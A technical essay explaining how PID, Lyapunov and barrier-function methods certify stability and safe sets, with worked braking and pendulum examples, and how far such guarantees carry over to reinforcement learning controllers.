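# PID, Lyapunov-based and model predictive control as ways to certify safe sets, and whether their guarantees carry over to reinforcement learning agents

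## Feedback, safe sets and what a certificate says

Control engineering makes a machine or process behave as intended by measuring what it does and correcting it, as a thermostat does for a room and cruise control does for a car. Engineers call this feedback, and since the nineteenth century they have developed methods with proofs that, under stated assumptions, a temperature will settle at the chosen value or an aircraft will never leave the range of speeds in which it can fly. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, has lately produced controllers for hard tasks such as racing drones and making four-legged robots walk, but those controllers come with no such proofs. The older guarantees are narrower than they sound, and whether anyone can extend them to these controllers depends on exactly what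 they cover.

### The parts of a feedback loop

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will move. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. A *controller* is a rule that turns the current state, or whatever the sensors can measure of it, into an action such as a pedal position. Machine learning researchers call this a *policy*. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the system's motion but is not in the model, such as a gust or a slope, and it includes the model's own error.

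Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on combining the two fields, write the whole arrangement in two short equations:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)) and u(k) = π(x(k))

Here k counts time steps, x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance, π the policy and f the model of how the system moves. Substituting the second equation into the first eliminates the action and leaves a system whose only outside input is the disturbance. This system is called the *closed loop*, and nearly every guarantee in control theory is about it.

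PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control acts on the error, the gap between measurement and target. It adds three terms, based on the error's current value, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Running it takes only three tuned numbers, called gains, and no model of the system, so proving anything about it requires a separate model.

Lyapunov-based control uses an energy-like function of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The designer picks actions that make this function decrease along every trajectory, which drives the state to the target.

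Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions that respects all the limits, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. Theorists have to prove that a valid plan will still exist at the next step, usually by restricting where each plan may end.

### A car, a wall and 25 metres

A car can brake at 8 m/s² but cannot steer, and its only limit is that it must not hit the wall ahead. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), full braking stops it in 2.5 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 25 m to stop. If the car is 20 m from the wall at that speed, it has not yet broken its limit, but nothing the driver or the computer does can prevent a crash. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall at about 9 m/s.

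The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no limit. For the car, this is every state in which it has not hit the wall. A *safe set*, also called a *control invariant set*, is a part of the constraint set that the system can stay in forever with suitable control. The two differ because brakes, motors and rudders have limited strength.

The car's safe set takes only a few lines to work out. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres. With b = 8 this gives the condition

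distance ≥ v²/16

for a car moving towards the wall. Call the difference, distance minus v²/16, the margin. As the car drives on, the distance shrinks at the rate v. Under full braking the speed drops by 8 m/s every second, so v²/16 shrinks at the rate 2v × 8/16, which is again v. The two cancel. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more therefore keeps it until it stands still, and this proves that the car never has to leave the set. Any gentler braking makes the margin smaller, so a car that starts with a negative margin can never win it back. No state outside the set deserves to be in it, and the set is the largest one possible.

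Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, derive the same set in units where the strongest braking equals 1. They call the largest safe set the "viability kernel" and use "inevitable collision states" for states in which the car has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

The safe set restricts the choice of action very little. While the margin is positive, any use of the pedals is acceptable for the moment, including pressing the accelerator. The choice shrinks to a single action only when the margin is zero.

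The gap between the two sets also appears outside driving. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a pendulum balanced upright on a motor. It weighs 2 kg, is 1 m long, and may lean at most 0.3 radians (17 degrees) to either side. The motor can supply 3 newton-metres of torque, but at the permitted limit gravity exerts nearly 6, so the motor cannot hold the pendulum there, or anywhere beyond about 0.15 radians. In about half of the permitted range, then, the motor cannot stop the pendulum from falling past the limit, even if it starts at rest. For Wabersich and colleagues, the general difficulty is that an unsafe action usually causes no immediate failure. A driver who holds the wheel wrongly for a fraction of a second is still on the road, but may already be unable to avoid leaving it.

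The safe set in the car example is valid only if the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². On a wet road where they manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 30 m from the wall, it is well inside the computed safe set but will still hit the wall at more than 12 m/s.

The usual remedy is to account for the worst-case disturbance when defining the set. Suppose slopes and gusts can reduce braking by up to 1 m/s². The condition becomes distance ≥ v²/14, so at 20 m/s the car must keep 28.6 m instead of 25 m. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, treats the worst case as a game between the controller and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. The opponent can react immediately to each control action but cannot foresee it. A guarantee that holds against this opponent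 also holds against any disturbance that depends on less information, such as ordinary weather.

Some modelling errors are harmless. *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) includes air drag and gets a stopping distance of

(1/2c) × ln(1 + (c/b) × v²)

where b is again the braking and c measures the drag. With b = 8 and c = 0.0003 per metre, the answer at 20 m/s is 24.8 m. Leaving out the drag costs 20 cm of road and endangers nobody. Leaving out the rain can kill someone. So it matters less how large a model's error is than which way it points.

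### Settling down and staying inside

Besides safety in this sense, control theorists prove *stability*. A target state is stable if the closed loop, started near it, stays near it, and *asymptotically stable* if the loop also converges to it. Schoellig and colleagues express asymptotic stability as an inequality in which the distance from the target at step k is at most β(initial distance, k), where β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as k increases. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the target. For a marble in a bowl, this region is the bowl, because a marble released beyond the rim rolls away.

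When a disturbance never stops, the guarantee usually has to be weaker. The state converges to a neighbourhood of the target, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the size of the disturbance.

Stability doesn't guarantee safety, though people often assume it does. One of the example controllers in Hobbs and colleagues' paper sets the acceleration to minus the position minus the velocity, with the target at position zero. If nothing limits the acceleration, this loop is stable and converges to the target from every starting state. But if it parks the car from rest 5 m from the parking mark, the car rolls about 0.8 m past the mark before it comes back, so it hits the wall if the wall is half a metre beyond the mark. The inequality with β does limit how far the state can stray, but that limit can easily exceed the available space.

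It is just as common for a system to stay safe without reaching its goal. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so engineers often choose a holding circle as its safe fallback. An aircraft that circles forever at a safe height never breaks a limit, but it never reaches its destination either.

A Lyapunov function, which proves convergence, can also certify a safe set. The loop cannot leave the region where the function stays below a fixed level, so if that region fits inside the limits, it is a safe set. Hobbs and colleagues do this for their example controller, with position and speed both limited to between −1 and 1, and get an ellipse inside the permitted square. The ellipse is a valid safe set but not the largest, because the function was built to prove convergence without regard to the limits. To prove safety directly, theorists use a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly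 on the safe set and cannot fall fast enough to become negative. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, treat the two functions as complementary, with Lyapunov functions for convergence and barrier functions for safety.

### If the model holds, then for all time

A *certificate* is a mathematical object, such as a function or a backup plan, whose checked properties prove stability or safety for a stated model. The car's margin is one. Every safety certificate has the same logical form:

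If the system moves as the model describes, the disturbance stays within its bound, and the starting state lies in the safe set, then the state stays in the safe set for all time.

The "then" part is a stronger claim than any amount of testing can establish, since a thousand test runs cover only a thousand starting states and each run ends. Certificates fail when the "if" part is false. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. Wabersich and colleagues add that every method they survey relies on a model, and that deriving and verifying models is among the most time-consuming parts of designing such controllers. A proof therefore moves the doubt from the controller to the model, which is often a good trade because physicists and test engineers know how to check a figure like 8 m/s².

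A function that only approximates a certificate is therefore not a certificate. Suppose someone trains a neural network to reproduce the car's margin and finds an average error of 10 cm on the test data. The network could still overestimate the margin by 3 m at some speed that the data missed. The dissertation on robot navigation notes that, for learned safety functions in general, a small error near the boundary can label an unsafe state as safe, and a low error at the sampled states does not guarantee anything about the states between them.

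Its partial remedy is to build the network so that it can only subtract from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Whatever its errors, the network can then never label a spot inside a detected obstacle as safe. It can still label a car as safe when the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 20 m from the wall. The proof covers only the constraint set, and the rest needs experimental evidence.

"Certification" also has a second, separate meaning. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft by determining that it conforms to a set of standards for its class. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this from verification, validation and assurance. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system works as intended.

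Commercial aviation reserves the phrase "extremely improbable" for failures expected about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for some 114,000 years to log that many, so much of the evidence for safety has to come from analysis rather than testing. A mathematical certificate can be part of that analysis, but it is separate from regulatory approval, which a controller can lack despite a valid proof or receive without one.

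### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent typically begins with no model of the system at all. At each step it observes the state and takes an action, and its surroundings (engineers call them the environment) return a new state and a number, the *reward*. The designer chooses the rule that produces the reward, and through it says what the task is. The agent's goal is a policy that makes the expected value of

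r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

as large as possible, where r(k) is the reward at step k. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its face value.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn a *value function*, which estimates the total discounted reward that a policy will collect from a given state. The *action-value function* does the same for a given state and next action. An agent that had the exact action values of the best policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. In practice, a neural network learns to estimate these values from experience.

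To gain experience, an agent needs *exploration*, because it can't find out what an action is worth without trying it. The simplest method is to take a random action with some small probability. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, an agent learns this way to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and then balance it. It eventually succeeds, but its performance sometimes gets worse during training, partly because of the random actions. This is fine for a pole in a simulator, but one random touch of the accelerator is enough to crash a car that is 25 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s.

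Schoellig and colleagues note that the mathematical setting of reinforcement learning is equivalent to the equations of the feedback loop, with rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise. A trained policy is a controller that forms a closed loop with the car, and that loop may or may not have a safe set. Training does not produce a proof either way. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

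Part of the reason is that the objective is an average. Suppose the car receives a reward of −1 for every second of its trip and −1,000 for a crash, with no discounting. A policy that always arrives in 10 seconds scores −10. One that takes 8 seconds but crashes on one trip in a thousand scores −9 on average, so the agent will choose it. Raising the crash penalty to 3,000 lowers that score to −11 and reverses the ranking. But if the agent then finds a policy that is just as fast and crashes once in ten thousand trips, that policy scores −8.3, and the agent will choose it over the one that never crashes.

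A popular variant bounds the expected total of constraint violations. Kushwaha and Biron stress that this, too, is weaker than requiring every step of every run to satisfy the constraints. An individual run can still violate them severely while the average stays within the bound.

### Four ways to give a learning agent a guarantee

Kushwaha and Biron sort the published attempts by whether the certificate enters the learning process through the reward, the value estimate, the training loss, a constraint, a filter or a final check. Four broader groups are enough to judge what kind of guarantee results.

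1. **Let the agent tune a certified controller.** The controller keeps a known form, such as PID or MPC, and learning adjusts only its few parameters. The guarantee survives if every setting that the algorithm can try lies within the range that the proof covers. Since there is little to learn, learning can be quick: with Bayesian optimisation, a method that picks each trial from the results of the earlier ones, Schoellig and colleagues found a nearly optimal value for one parameter of a pole-balancing controller in five iterations.

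2. **Shape its reward.** The designer adds a term that pays the agent whenever a Lyapunov function falls. This can speed up learning and tends to produce calmer behaviour. But the agent is still maximising an average, so the certificate has become an incentive, and an incentive proves nothing.

3. **Certify the finished policy.** Training runs as usual. Afterwards someone freezes the network and looks for a Lyapunov or barrier function that proves the closed loop stable or safe. The proof, if it exists, is as good as any other in control theory, but it does nothing for the agent's conduct during training.

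4. **Put a safety filter around it.** A safety filter passes the agent's action if safety can still be certified afterwards, and otherwise changes it. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) does this on a simulated motorway with the braking arithmetic from above. The gap to the car in front must exceed a fixed minimum now, and must still exceed it if both cars brake to a standstill. With brakes of 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s behind one at 15 m/s needs 11 m plus that minimum. The rule translates into a lowest and a highest permitted action in each state, and the software clips whatever the agent proposes to that interval. Safety stays out of the reward altogether.

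## Proofs about PID control

Most feedback loops in industry run on PID. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used PID. Proofs about PID came much later than its widespread use. *On the Capability of PID Control for Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (Zhao and Guo, 2016) examined what PID can do for nonlinear systems. Until then, the theory had dealt mainly with linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, although hardly any real machine is linear. Ten years later, the question has an exact answer for one important class of nonlinear systems.

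### The three terms

The PID law is

u = kp × e + ki × (running total of e) + kd × (rate of change of e)

where u is the input to the system and e is the error, the target minus the measurement. The "running total" is the integral of the error over time.

One example is a rod standing upright on a motorised hinge. Its lean is in radians, and one unit of torque gives it an angular acceleration of 1 radian per second squared. Gravity pulls the rod over with a torque of 10 × sin(lean). With kp = 30, the proportional term responds to a lean of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) with a torque of 3 towards the vertical. Gravity's torque is only about 1, so the rod comes back. But the proportional term acts like a spring, so the rod reaches the vertical with some speed and swings past it. The derivative term damps the swing by opposing the rod's motion.

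If a steady breeze pushes on the rod with a torque of 1 and only those two terms act, the rod comes to rest leaning 0.05 radians, because for each radian of lean the spring supplies 30 units of torque and gravity cancels 10 of them. A larger kp reduces the lean but can't remove it, since the proportional term produces torque only when there is an error.

The integral term acts on the sum of past errors, so it can produce torque even when the current error is zero. When the loop is at rest, this sum is constant, which is possible only if the error is zero. The loop can therefore rest only at the target. With ki = 50, the sum settles at a magnitude of 0.02 radian-seconds, and the integral term then supplies exactly the torque that cancels the breeze.

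This argument needs no model of gravity or the breeze, which is largely why PID works so well on systems that nobody has modelled. But it only shows where the loop can rest, and the loop might never come to rest. An integral term that is too strong keeps pushing after the error is gone, and the rod swings further each time.

### The exact region of gains

*Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (Zhao, Zhu and Guo, 2026) proves exactly which gains avoid this. It covers systems that follow Newton's second law in one coordinate, where the acceleration is a smooth function of position, velocity and input. The engineer needs to know only three bounds on that function.

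- An extra unit of displacement adds at most L1 to the acceleration in the same direction. (Gravity does this to the upright rod. Zhao and colleagues use the term "anti-stiffness".)
- An extra unit of speed adds at most L2 to the acceleration in the same direction ("anti-damping").
- An extra unit of input adds at least 1 to the acceleration.

The theorem is that one fixed choice of gains drives the error and its rate of change to zero, for every such function, every constant target and every starting state, if and only if

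ki > 0, kp > L1, and (kp − L1)(kd − L2) > ki.

For the rod, L1 = 10, because the slope of 10 × sin(lean) never exceeds 10. We set L2 = 1 to allow for a motor drive that slightly reinforces motion. With kp = 30 and kd = 6, (kp − L1)(kd − L2) = 20 × 5 = 100, so ki = 50 satisfies the theorem's condition and ki = 150 does not.

The bounds on displacement and speed apply in one direction only. A spring that pulls the system back may have any stiffness, and its stiffness may grow without limit as it stretches. The class is therefore very large, and it is surprising that three short inequalities settle the question for every system in it.

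They do so because the class has a worst member, the linear system whose acceleration is L1 × position + L2 × velocity + u. This system belongs to the class, so gains that fail on it fail on the class. Under PID control its error obeys

e‴ + (kd − L2) e″ + (kp − L1) e′ + ki e = 0

and the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test on the coefficients of such equations, shows that every solution dies out exactly when the three inequalities hold. For the worst case in the rod example, ki = 50 gives an oscillation that halves about every 0.9 seconds. At ki = 100 it continues forever with a period of 1.4 seconds, and at ki = 150 it doubles every 1.5 seconds.

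The hard part is proving the converse, that gains which work on this one linear system also work on every nonlinear one. For systems with two state variables and a resting point at the target, it is enough to check that the linearisation of the nonlinear loop is stable at every state, by the Markus–Yamabe theorem. With three variables this check can fail, and the integral term adds a third variable to position and velocity. Zhao and colleagues therefore use more of the loop's structure. Their bounds imply that its sensitivities to the running total, the error and the error's rate of change keep certain minimum proportions to one another at every state. They use these proportions to construct an energy-like function that falls whenever a particular state variable is non-zero. This function bounds two of the three variables (after a change of coordinates), and a separate comparison argument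 bounds the third. The whole state must then converge to the target.

"If and only if" applies to the class of systems as a whole, but people can easily misread it as a claim about their own machine. The theorem rules out ki = 110 for the rod when L2 = 1 because some system in the class will oscillate out of control. An engineer who knows more about the system can choose from a wider range of gains. If the engineer can establish that nothing in the motor reinforces motion by more than 0.1, the product rises to 20 × 5.9 = 118 and ki = 110 becomes acceptable.

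### Ten years of narrowing

In 2016 Zhao and Guo proved that suitable gains exist for every second-order system whose forces change at a limited rate in both directions, and they gave a method for finding some. For the rod, their method requires both kp and kd to be above 50 (in absolute value, since their error has the opposite sign), while kp = 30 and kd = 6 are enough under the 2026 theorem. The difference matters in practice because large gains require more motor output and a large kd amplifies sensor noise.

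The same paper showed that if the force that drives the system away grows faster than linearly with the state, then for any gains there is a starting state from which the controller never brings the error down. The 2026 result is consistent with this, since it allows faster growth only in forces that pull the system back.

Zhao and Guo (2017) gave explicit sufficient conditions in *PID controller design for second order nonlinear uncertain systems*, and found the exact region of gains for the special case in which the force depends linearly on velocity. Later work extended the sufficient conditions to systems that respond nonlinearly to the input. Xiang and Zhao (2025) sought exact conditions for systems with several inputs and outputs in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for PID Design of MIMO Nonlinear Systems*. The exact region was still unknown for the general one-coordinate case,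 where the sufficient conditions might exclude gains that work.

### What convergence leaves open

The theorem proves stability but does not give a safe set. For the rod, overshoot is unavoidable. Standing upright in still air takes no torque, so the running total of the error must end at zero. If it also starts at zero, the positive and negative errors must cancel, so a rod that starts out leaning must swing past the vertical under any gains the theorem allows. With kp = 30, ki = 50 and kd = 6, and no friction, a rod released from a 5-degree lean swings about 3 degrees to the other side.

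The proofs also don't guarantee a speed of convergence. Zhao and colleagues show that for a system pulled back by a force proportional to the cube of its displacement, no single exponential convergence rate holds for all starting states, whichever admissible gains the engineer picks.

Zhao and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover delay, which they leave for future work. For the frictionless rod near the vertical, with the gains above, a delay of about 0.12 seconds between measurement and torque is enough to make the loop unstable. They also leave open what happens when the controller runs on a computer that acts at fixed intervals. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (Mishra, Wu and Xu, 2026) analyzes this for a much simpler system, a robot joint with one state variable under proportional and integral control. In continuous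 time, if kp is positive, the system is stable for any positive ki. On a computer, in the paper's simplest approximation, ki must stay below (1 + K × kp)/(K × Δt), where K is the strength of the joint's response and Δt is the interval between updates. With K = 1 and kp = 10, the limit is 1,100 at 100 updates a second and 110 at 10 updates a second.

The result also does not extend to higher-order systems. A motor whose torque takes time to build up adds a third variable to the rod's position and speed, and the 2016 paper proves that for third-order systems no fixed PID gains work for the whole class, however tight the bound on the unknown forces. *Extended PID Control of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2019) handles such systems by adding further derivative terms, but its guarantees often hold only for starting states within a range chosen in advance.

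Zhao and colleagues prove that the same gain region remains exact for several coordinates if the coupling is symmetric, meaning that moving coordinate A pushes on B just as moving B pushes on A. Ordinary springs between two masses produce symmetric coupling, but a shaft spinning in an oil-filled bearing has asymmetric coupling, because a sideways displacement produces a force at right angles to it. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if asymmetric coupling can be arbitrarily strong, no fixed gains regulate every system in the class, even with separate gains for each coordinate. An engineer with a robot arm therefore has to check the symmetry before using the inequalities.

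### When the motor runs out of torque

Every real motor has a maximum output. When a controller commands more than that, the motor *saturates*, and increasing the command further has no effect. The theorem requires each extra unit of input to add at least one unit of acceleration everywhere, so it no longer applies under saturation.

Suppose the rod's motor can supply at most 2 units of torque. Gravity's torque is greater than that once sin(lean) exceeds 0.2, at about 11.5 degrees. If the rod starts at rest beyond that angle, no controller can push it directly upright. A controller would have to let the rod fall and swing it up through the bottom. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) gives the pendulum as an example in which a certified PID controller reaches the upright position from any starting angle, but this is true only if the motor is strong enough.

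With a weak one, the most that anyone can prove is a region of attraction. The calculation is short if the integral term is left out for the moment, with kp = 30, kd = 6 and no friction. Write x for the lean and v for its rate of change, and consider

V = v²/2 + 15x² − 10(1 − cos x)

which is the energy of motion, plus the energy stored in the controller's "spring", minus the energy that gravity has released. While the motor can deliver what the controller requests, V falls at the rate 6v². The request is 30x + 6v in size, so the engineer looks for the largest value of V at which every state with that value or less keeps the request within 2. The state can't leave this set, the motor never saturates inside it, and the rod converges. From rest, the set reaches to a lean of 2.8 degrees. *Boundary control of cascaded ODE-Heat equations under actuator saturation* (2016) uses the same idea for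 a system coupled to a heat-conducting medium.

The proof certifies recovery only up to 2.8 degrees, well short of 11.5, because of the function it uses. The term 15x² can be replaced with the energy of a spring whose pull stops growing when it reaches 2. The new function never rises, even while the motor is saturated, because the derivative term can only add to the braking or leave it unchanged. It increases with the lean up to 11.5 degrees, the angle where gravity equals the motor's maximum, so the rod recovers from rest at any smaller lean. The certified range is four times as wide with the same rod, motor and gains.

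For larger systems, engineers need a more mechanical method. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) writes the saturated loop as the ideal linear loop minus a "dead zone", the part of the request that the motor fails to deliver. The dead zone is zero for requests within the motor's maximum, and at most half the request for requests up to twice that maximum. A certificate that holds for every shortfall from zero to half the request therefore also holds under saturation, as long as the state stays where requests are at most twice the maximum. *A Minimax Linear Quadratic Gaussian Method for Antiwindup Control Synthesis* (2011) similarly treats saturation as an uncertainty of limited size.

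### Windup and its cure

The integral term makes saturation worse through what engineers call *windup*. If someone holds the rod at a 5-degree lean for ten seconds, the error is 0.087 radians and the running total grows to 0.87. With ki = 50, the integral term alone comes to almost 44 units of torque, but the motor can supply only 2. When the person lets go, the motor pushes the rod at full strength towards the vertical, past it, and down the other side. Only an error of the opposite sign can reduce the running total, and the rod falls long before enough has accumulated.

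The simplest cure is to stop adding to the total while the motor is saturated. A common alternative, *back-calculation*, adds a correction at every step. In the version that Mishra and colleagues use, the total grows at the rate

e + (delivered input − requested input)/Kaw

where Kaw sets how strong the correction is, and smaller values correct harder. While the motor delivers everything, the second term vanishes and the integral works as usual. For the rod in the person's hand, with Kaw = 1, the total stops changing when the request exceeds the maximum by just 0.087 units. The controller then asks for about 2.1 units instead of 46 (the 44 plus the proportional term's share), and it can reverse almost as soon as the person lets go.

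Anti-windup prevents the controller from wasting torque, but it doesn't make the motor stronger, so the 11.5-degree limit doesn't change. It also changes the loop, so a stability proof for the original loop doesn't automatically carry over. *Scenario optimization with certificates* handles this by including the compensator in the system it certifies. *Integral Action in Output Feedback for multi-input multi-output nonlinear systems* (2015) modifies the integrator so that the Lyapunov functions from the original proof still work.

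### Agents that tune the gains

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes an agent that observes how a PID loop responds and proposes new gains, but never commands a valve or fan directly. In the review's formulation, software projects each proposal onto a set of gains that keep the loop stable.

For systems that the 2026 theorem covers, the three inequalities define such a set, and a computer can check them almost instantly. If the software then holds the gains fixed, the guarantee applies in full, regardless of how the agent chose them, how well it learned or what its reward was. A bad agent may choose gains that make the loop slow or jumpy, but the loop will still converge.

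The region of gains that the theorem covers isn't convex. With L1 = 10 and L2 = 1, it includes kp = 20, ki = 9, kd = 2, where the product is 10, and kp = 40, ki = 140, kd = 6, where the product is 150. Halfway between them, at kp = 30, ki = 74.5, kd = 4, the product is only 60, which is less than ki, so the midpoint falls outside the region. An agent that blends two settings from the region can therefore end up outside it, so the software has to check the gains it will actually use.

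Engineers often have no exact region of safe gains and settle for weaker protection. In *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026), which concerns advertising bids, the agent picks from a fixed set of multipliers around the gains already in production, so engineers can at least examine every option beforehand. The paper's evidence comes from A/B tests on live traffic.

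Mishra and colleagues tune PID gains by Bayesian optimisation, in simulation only. Their software first discards gains that fail an analytic stability test for the simple joint model, then those that perform badly in a short trial run. The two checks rejected 11.6 per cent of randomly sampled gains. Over a randomised family of joints with delays, noise and tighter torque limits, the tuning cut the median accumulated error from 0.687 to 0.470 while keeping median overshoot below 2 per cent. They call the procedure "hybrid-certified", but only the analytic test is a certificate in the sense used here, and it covers the simple model, not the randomised family.

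*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) starts from a cautious PID controller that engineers already know to be stable. The agent tries one set of gains per episode, and a supervisor program adds up the tracking error during the episode. If the total passes the level that the cautious controller achieves, the supervisor switches back to that controller. In simulations of a second-order process with a delay, this kept the loop stable throughout training. The switch helps only if the cautious controller can still recover the process from the state the agent's gains have put it in. With the weak motor, the rod may already be leaning at 15 degrees when the supervisor switches, which is too far for the cautious controller to recover it.

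### Changing the gains while the loop runs

The theorem assumes fixed gains. An agent that changes them during operation can destabilise the loop without ever leaving the proven region.

The mechanism is the one by which a child pumps a swing. For the worst-case linear system with L1 = 10 and L2 = 1, and with kd = 1.5 and ki = 0.1 (too small to matter here), the theorem admits both kp = 20 and kp = 50. Either value alone would bring the system to rest. But if the controller uses kp = 50 whenever the system is moving towards the target and kp = 20 whenever it is moving away, the higher gain accelerates the system hard on the way in and the lower gain is slow to stop it on the way out. Even after the losses to damping, each swing is about two thirds larger than the last.

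Some existing agents have this much freedom. In *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025), an agent observes a robot's joint positions and velocities and can change the proportional and derivative gains by up to 20 per cent at each step. Five increases of 20 per cent would take kp from 20 to almost 50. A penalty in the reward discourages large changes but does not prevent them.

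One remedy is a minimum time between switches, the *dwell time*. Suppose that, under each controller on its own, the state k steps after a switch is at most κ × ρᵏ times as large as it was at the switch, with κ above 1 and ρ below 1. The factor κ allows for a temporary rise, as with the swing. If the controller stays in place long enough for κ × ρᵏ to drop below 1, each stretch ends with a smaller state than it began with, so the rises can't accumulate. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) implements this as a filter between the learning algorithm and the system, with a dwell time greater than log κ / log(1/ρ). For κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, that means 11 steps. With disturbances, the state stays bounded instead of shrinking to zero, whatever sequence of controllers the learning algorithm proposes. The drawback is that the algorithm can't change controllers for 11 steps, even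 if it has just made a poor choice.

In simulations from *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), each controller was stable on its own, but switching between them frequently made the system unstable. The theoretical threshold for stability was an average of 1.3 seconds between switches, and it rose as the loop's delay increased.

The other remedy is to find one energy-like function that decreases under every gain setting the agent may choose. The agent can then change gains arbitrarily often. The pumped system above has no such function, because its swings grow, but adding damping can make one exist. With the integral term left out, a standard test called the circle criterion shows that kd above about 4.2 is enough for any changes of kp between 20 and 50, so the rod's kd of 6 would be enough.

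## Proofs with Lyapunov and barrier functions

The rod with the weak motor recovers from any lean below 11.5 degrees because an energy-like function of its state never rises. This argument doesn't depend on PID. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the general version in 1892, and it applies to any closed loop, even one containing a neural network, as long as someone can find a suitable function.

### Lyapunov's direct method

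Schoellig and colleagues state the method for a discrete-time closed loop, x(k+1) = F(x(k)), whose target is x = 0. The designer proposes a function V that is zero at the target and lies between two increasing functions of the distance from it, so V can be small only when the state is near the target. If no step from a state near the target increases V, the target is stable. If every such step also reduces V by at least an amount that grows with the distance and is zero only at the target, the target is asymptotically stable.

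The same property yields a safe set. For a level c, let S be the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c. If no step from a state in S increases V, a system that starts in S stays in S.

1. The loop starts in S, so V(x(0)) ≤ c.
2. The first step does not increase V, so V(x(1)) ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ c, which puts x(1) in S.
3. The same reasoning applies to x(1), then to x(2), and so on without end. The loop never leaves S.

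The state must also converge to the target. V starts at a finite value and can't go below zero. If the state kept returning to places more than a millimetre from the target, each visit would reduce V by at least some fixed amount, and V would eventually become negative. The same argument holds for any other distance.

For a system that moves continuously, safety needs to be checked only on the boundary of S. The state can leave S only through a point where V equals c, and it can't leave there if V is falling. Nagumo proved in 1942 that a set with a smooth boundary is safe for a given loop if and only if the motion never points outward on that boundary. Wabersich and colleagues note that this theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in steps. Such a system can jump over the boundary from well inside the set, so the check has to cover the whole set.

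### A correct certificate that misses safe states

Consider the one-variable loop

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + x(k)²

with V = x². After one step V equals x²(0.5 + x)², so it falls whenever 0.5 + x lies between −1 and 1, which means for every x between −1.5 and 0.5 except the target itself. The largest level set that fits into this range is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Every start inside it converges to zero.

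The whole range from −1.5 to 0.5 cannot be certified, even though V falls throughout it. From a start at −1.2, for example, the first step reduces V from 1.44 to 0.71 but moves the state to 0.84, where V rises, and from there the state grows without limit.

The true region of attraction runs from −1 to 0.5. A state between −1 and −0.5 lands between 0 and 0.5 after one step and then converges. A state at exactly −1 lands on 0.5 and stays there. The certificate is correct, but it leaves out a third of the states that converge.

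In this example, predicting one step ahead recovers the entire region of attraction. The next state, 0.5x + x², is never below −0.0625, and it is below 0.5 exactly when x lies between −1 and 0.5, so every state in that range enters the certified interval within one step. Predictive filters use the same idea with longer plans.

### When the input is still open

A *control Lyapunov function* V is one that some available input can reduce from every state other than the target. The theory is simplest for *control-affine* models, in which the input u enters linearly. V then changes at the rate a + b × u, where a is the rate without input and b is the effect of one unit of input. If b is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign makes V fall. So V is a control Lyapunov function if a is negative wherever b is zero, except at the target.

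In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that a control-affine system has a differentiable control Lyapunov function if and only if some controller that is reasonably smooth away from the target stabilises it. His proof did not construct the controller. Eduardo Sontag supplied a formula in 1989. For a single input it is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b

with u = 0 where b = 0. Substituting it into a + b × u gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the target. Take a state that grows at a rate equal to itself plus the input, and let V = x²/2. Then a = x² and b = x, the formula gives u = −2.41x, and the state shrinks at the rate 1.41x.

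The formula assumes that the input has no limit. If u can't exceed 1 in magnitude, no controller can bring this state back from 1 or beyond, because the state grows at least as fast as the input can reduce it. V is then a control Lyapunov function only between −1 and 1. The rod with the weak motor reaches the same kind of limit at 11.5 degrees.

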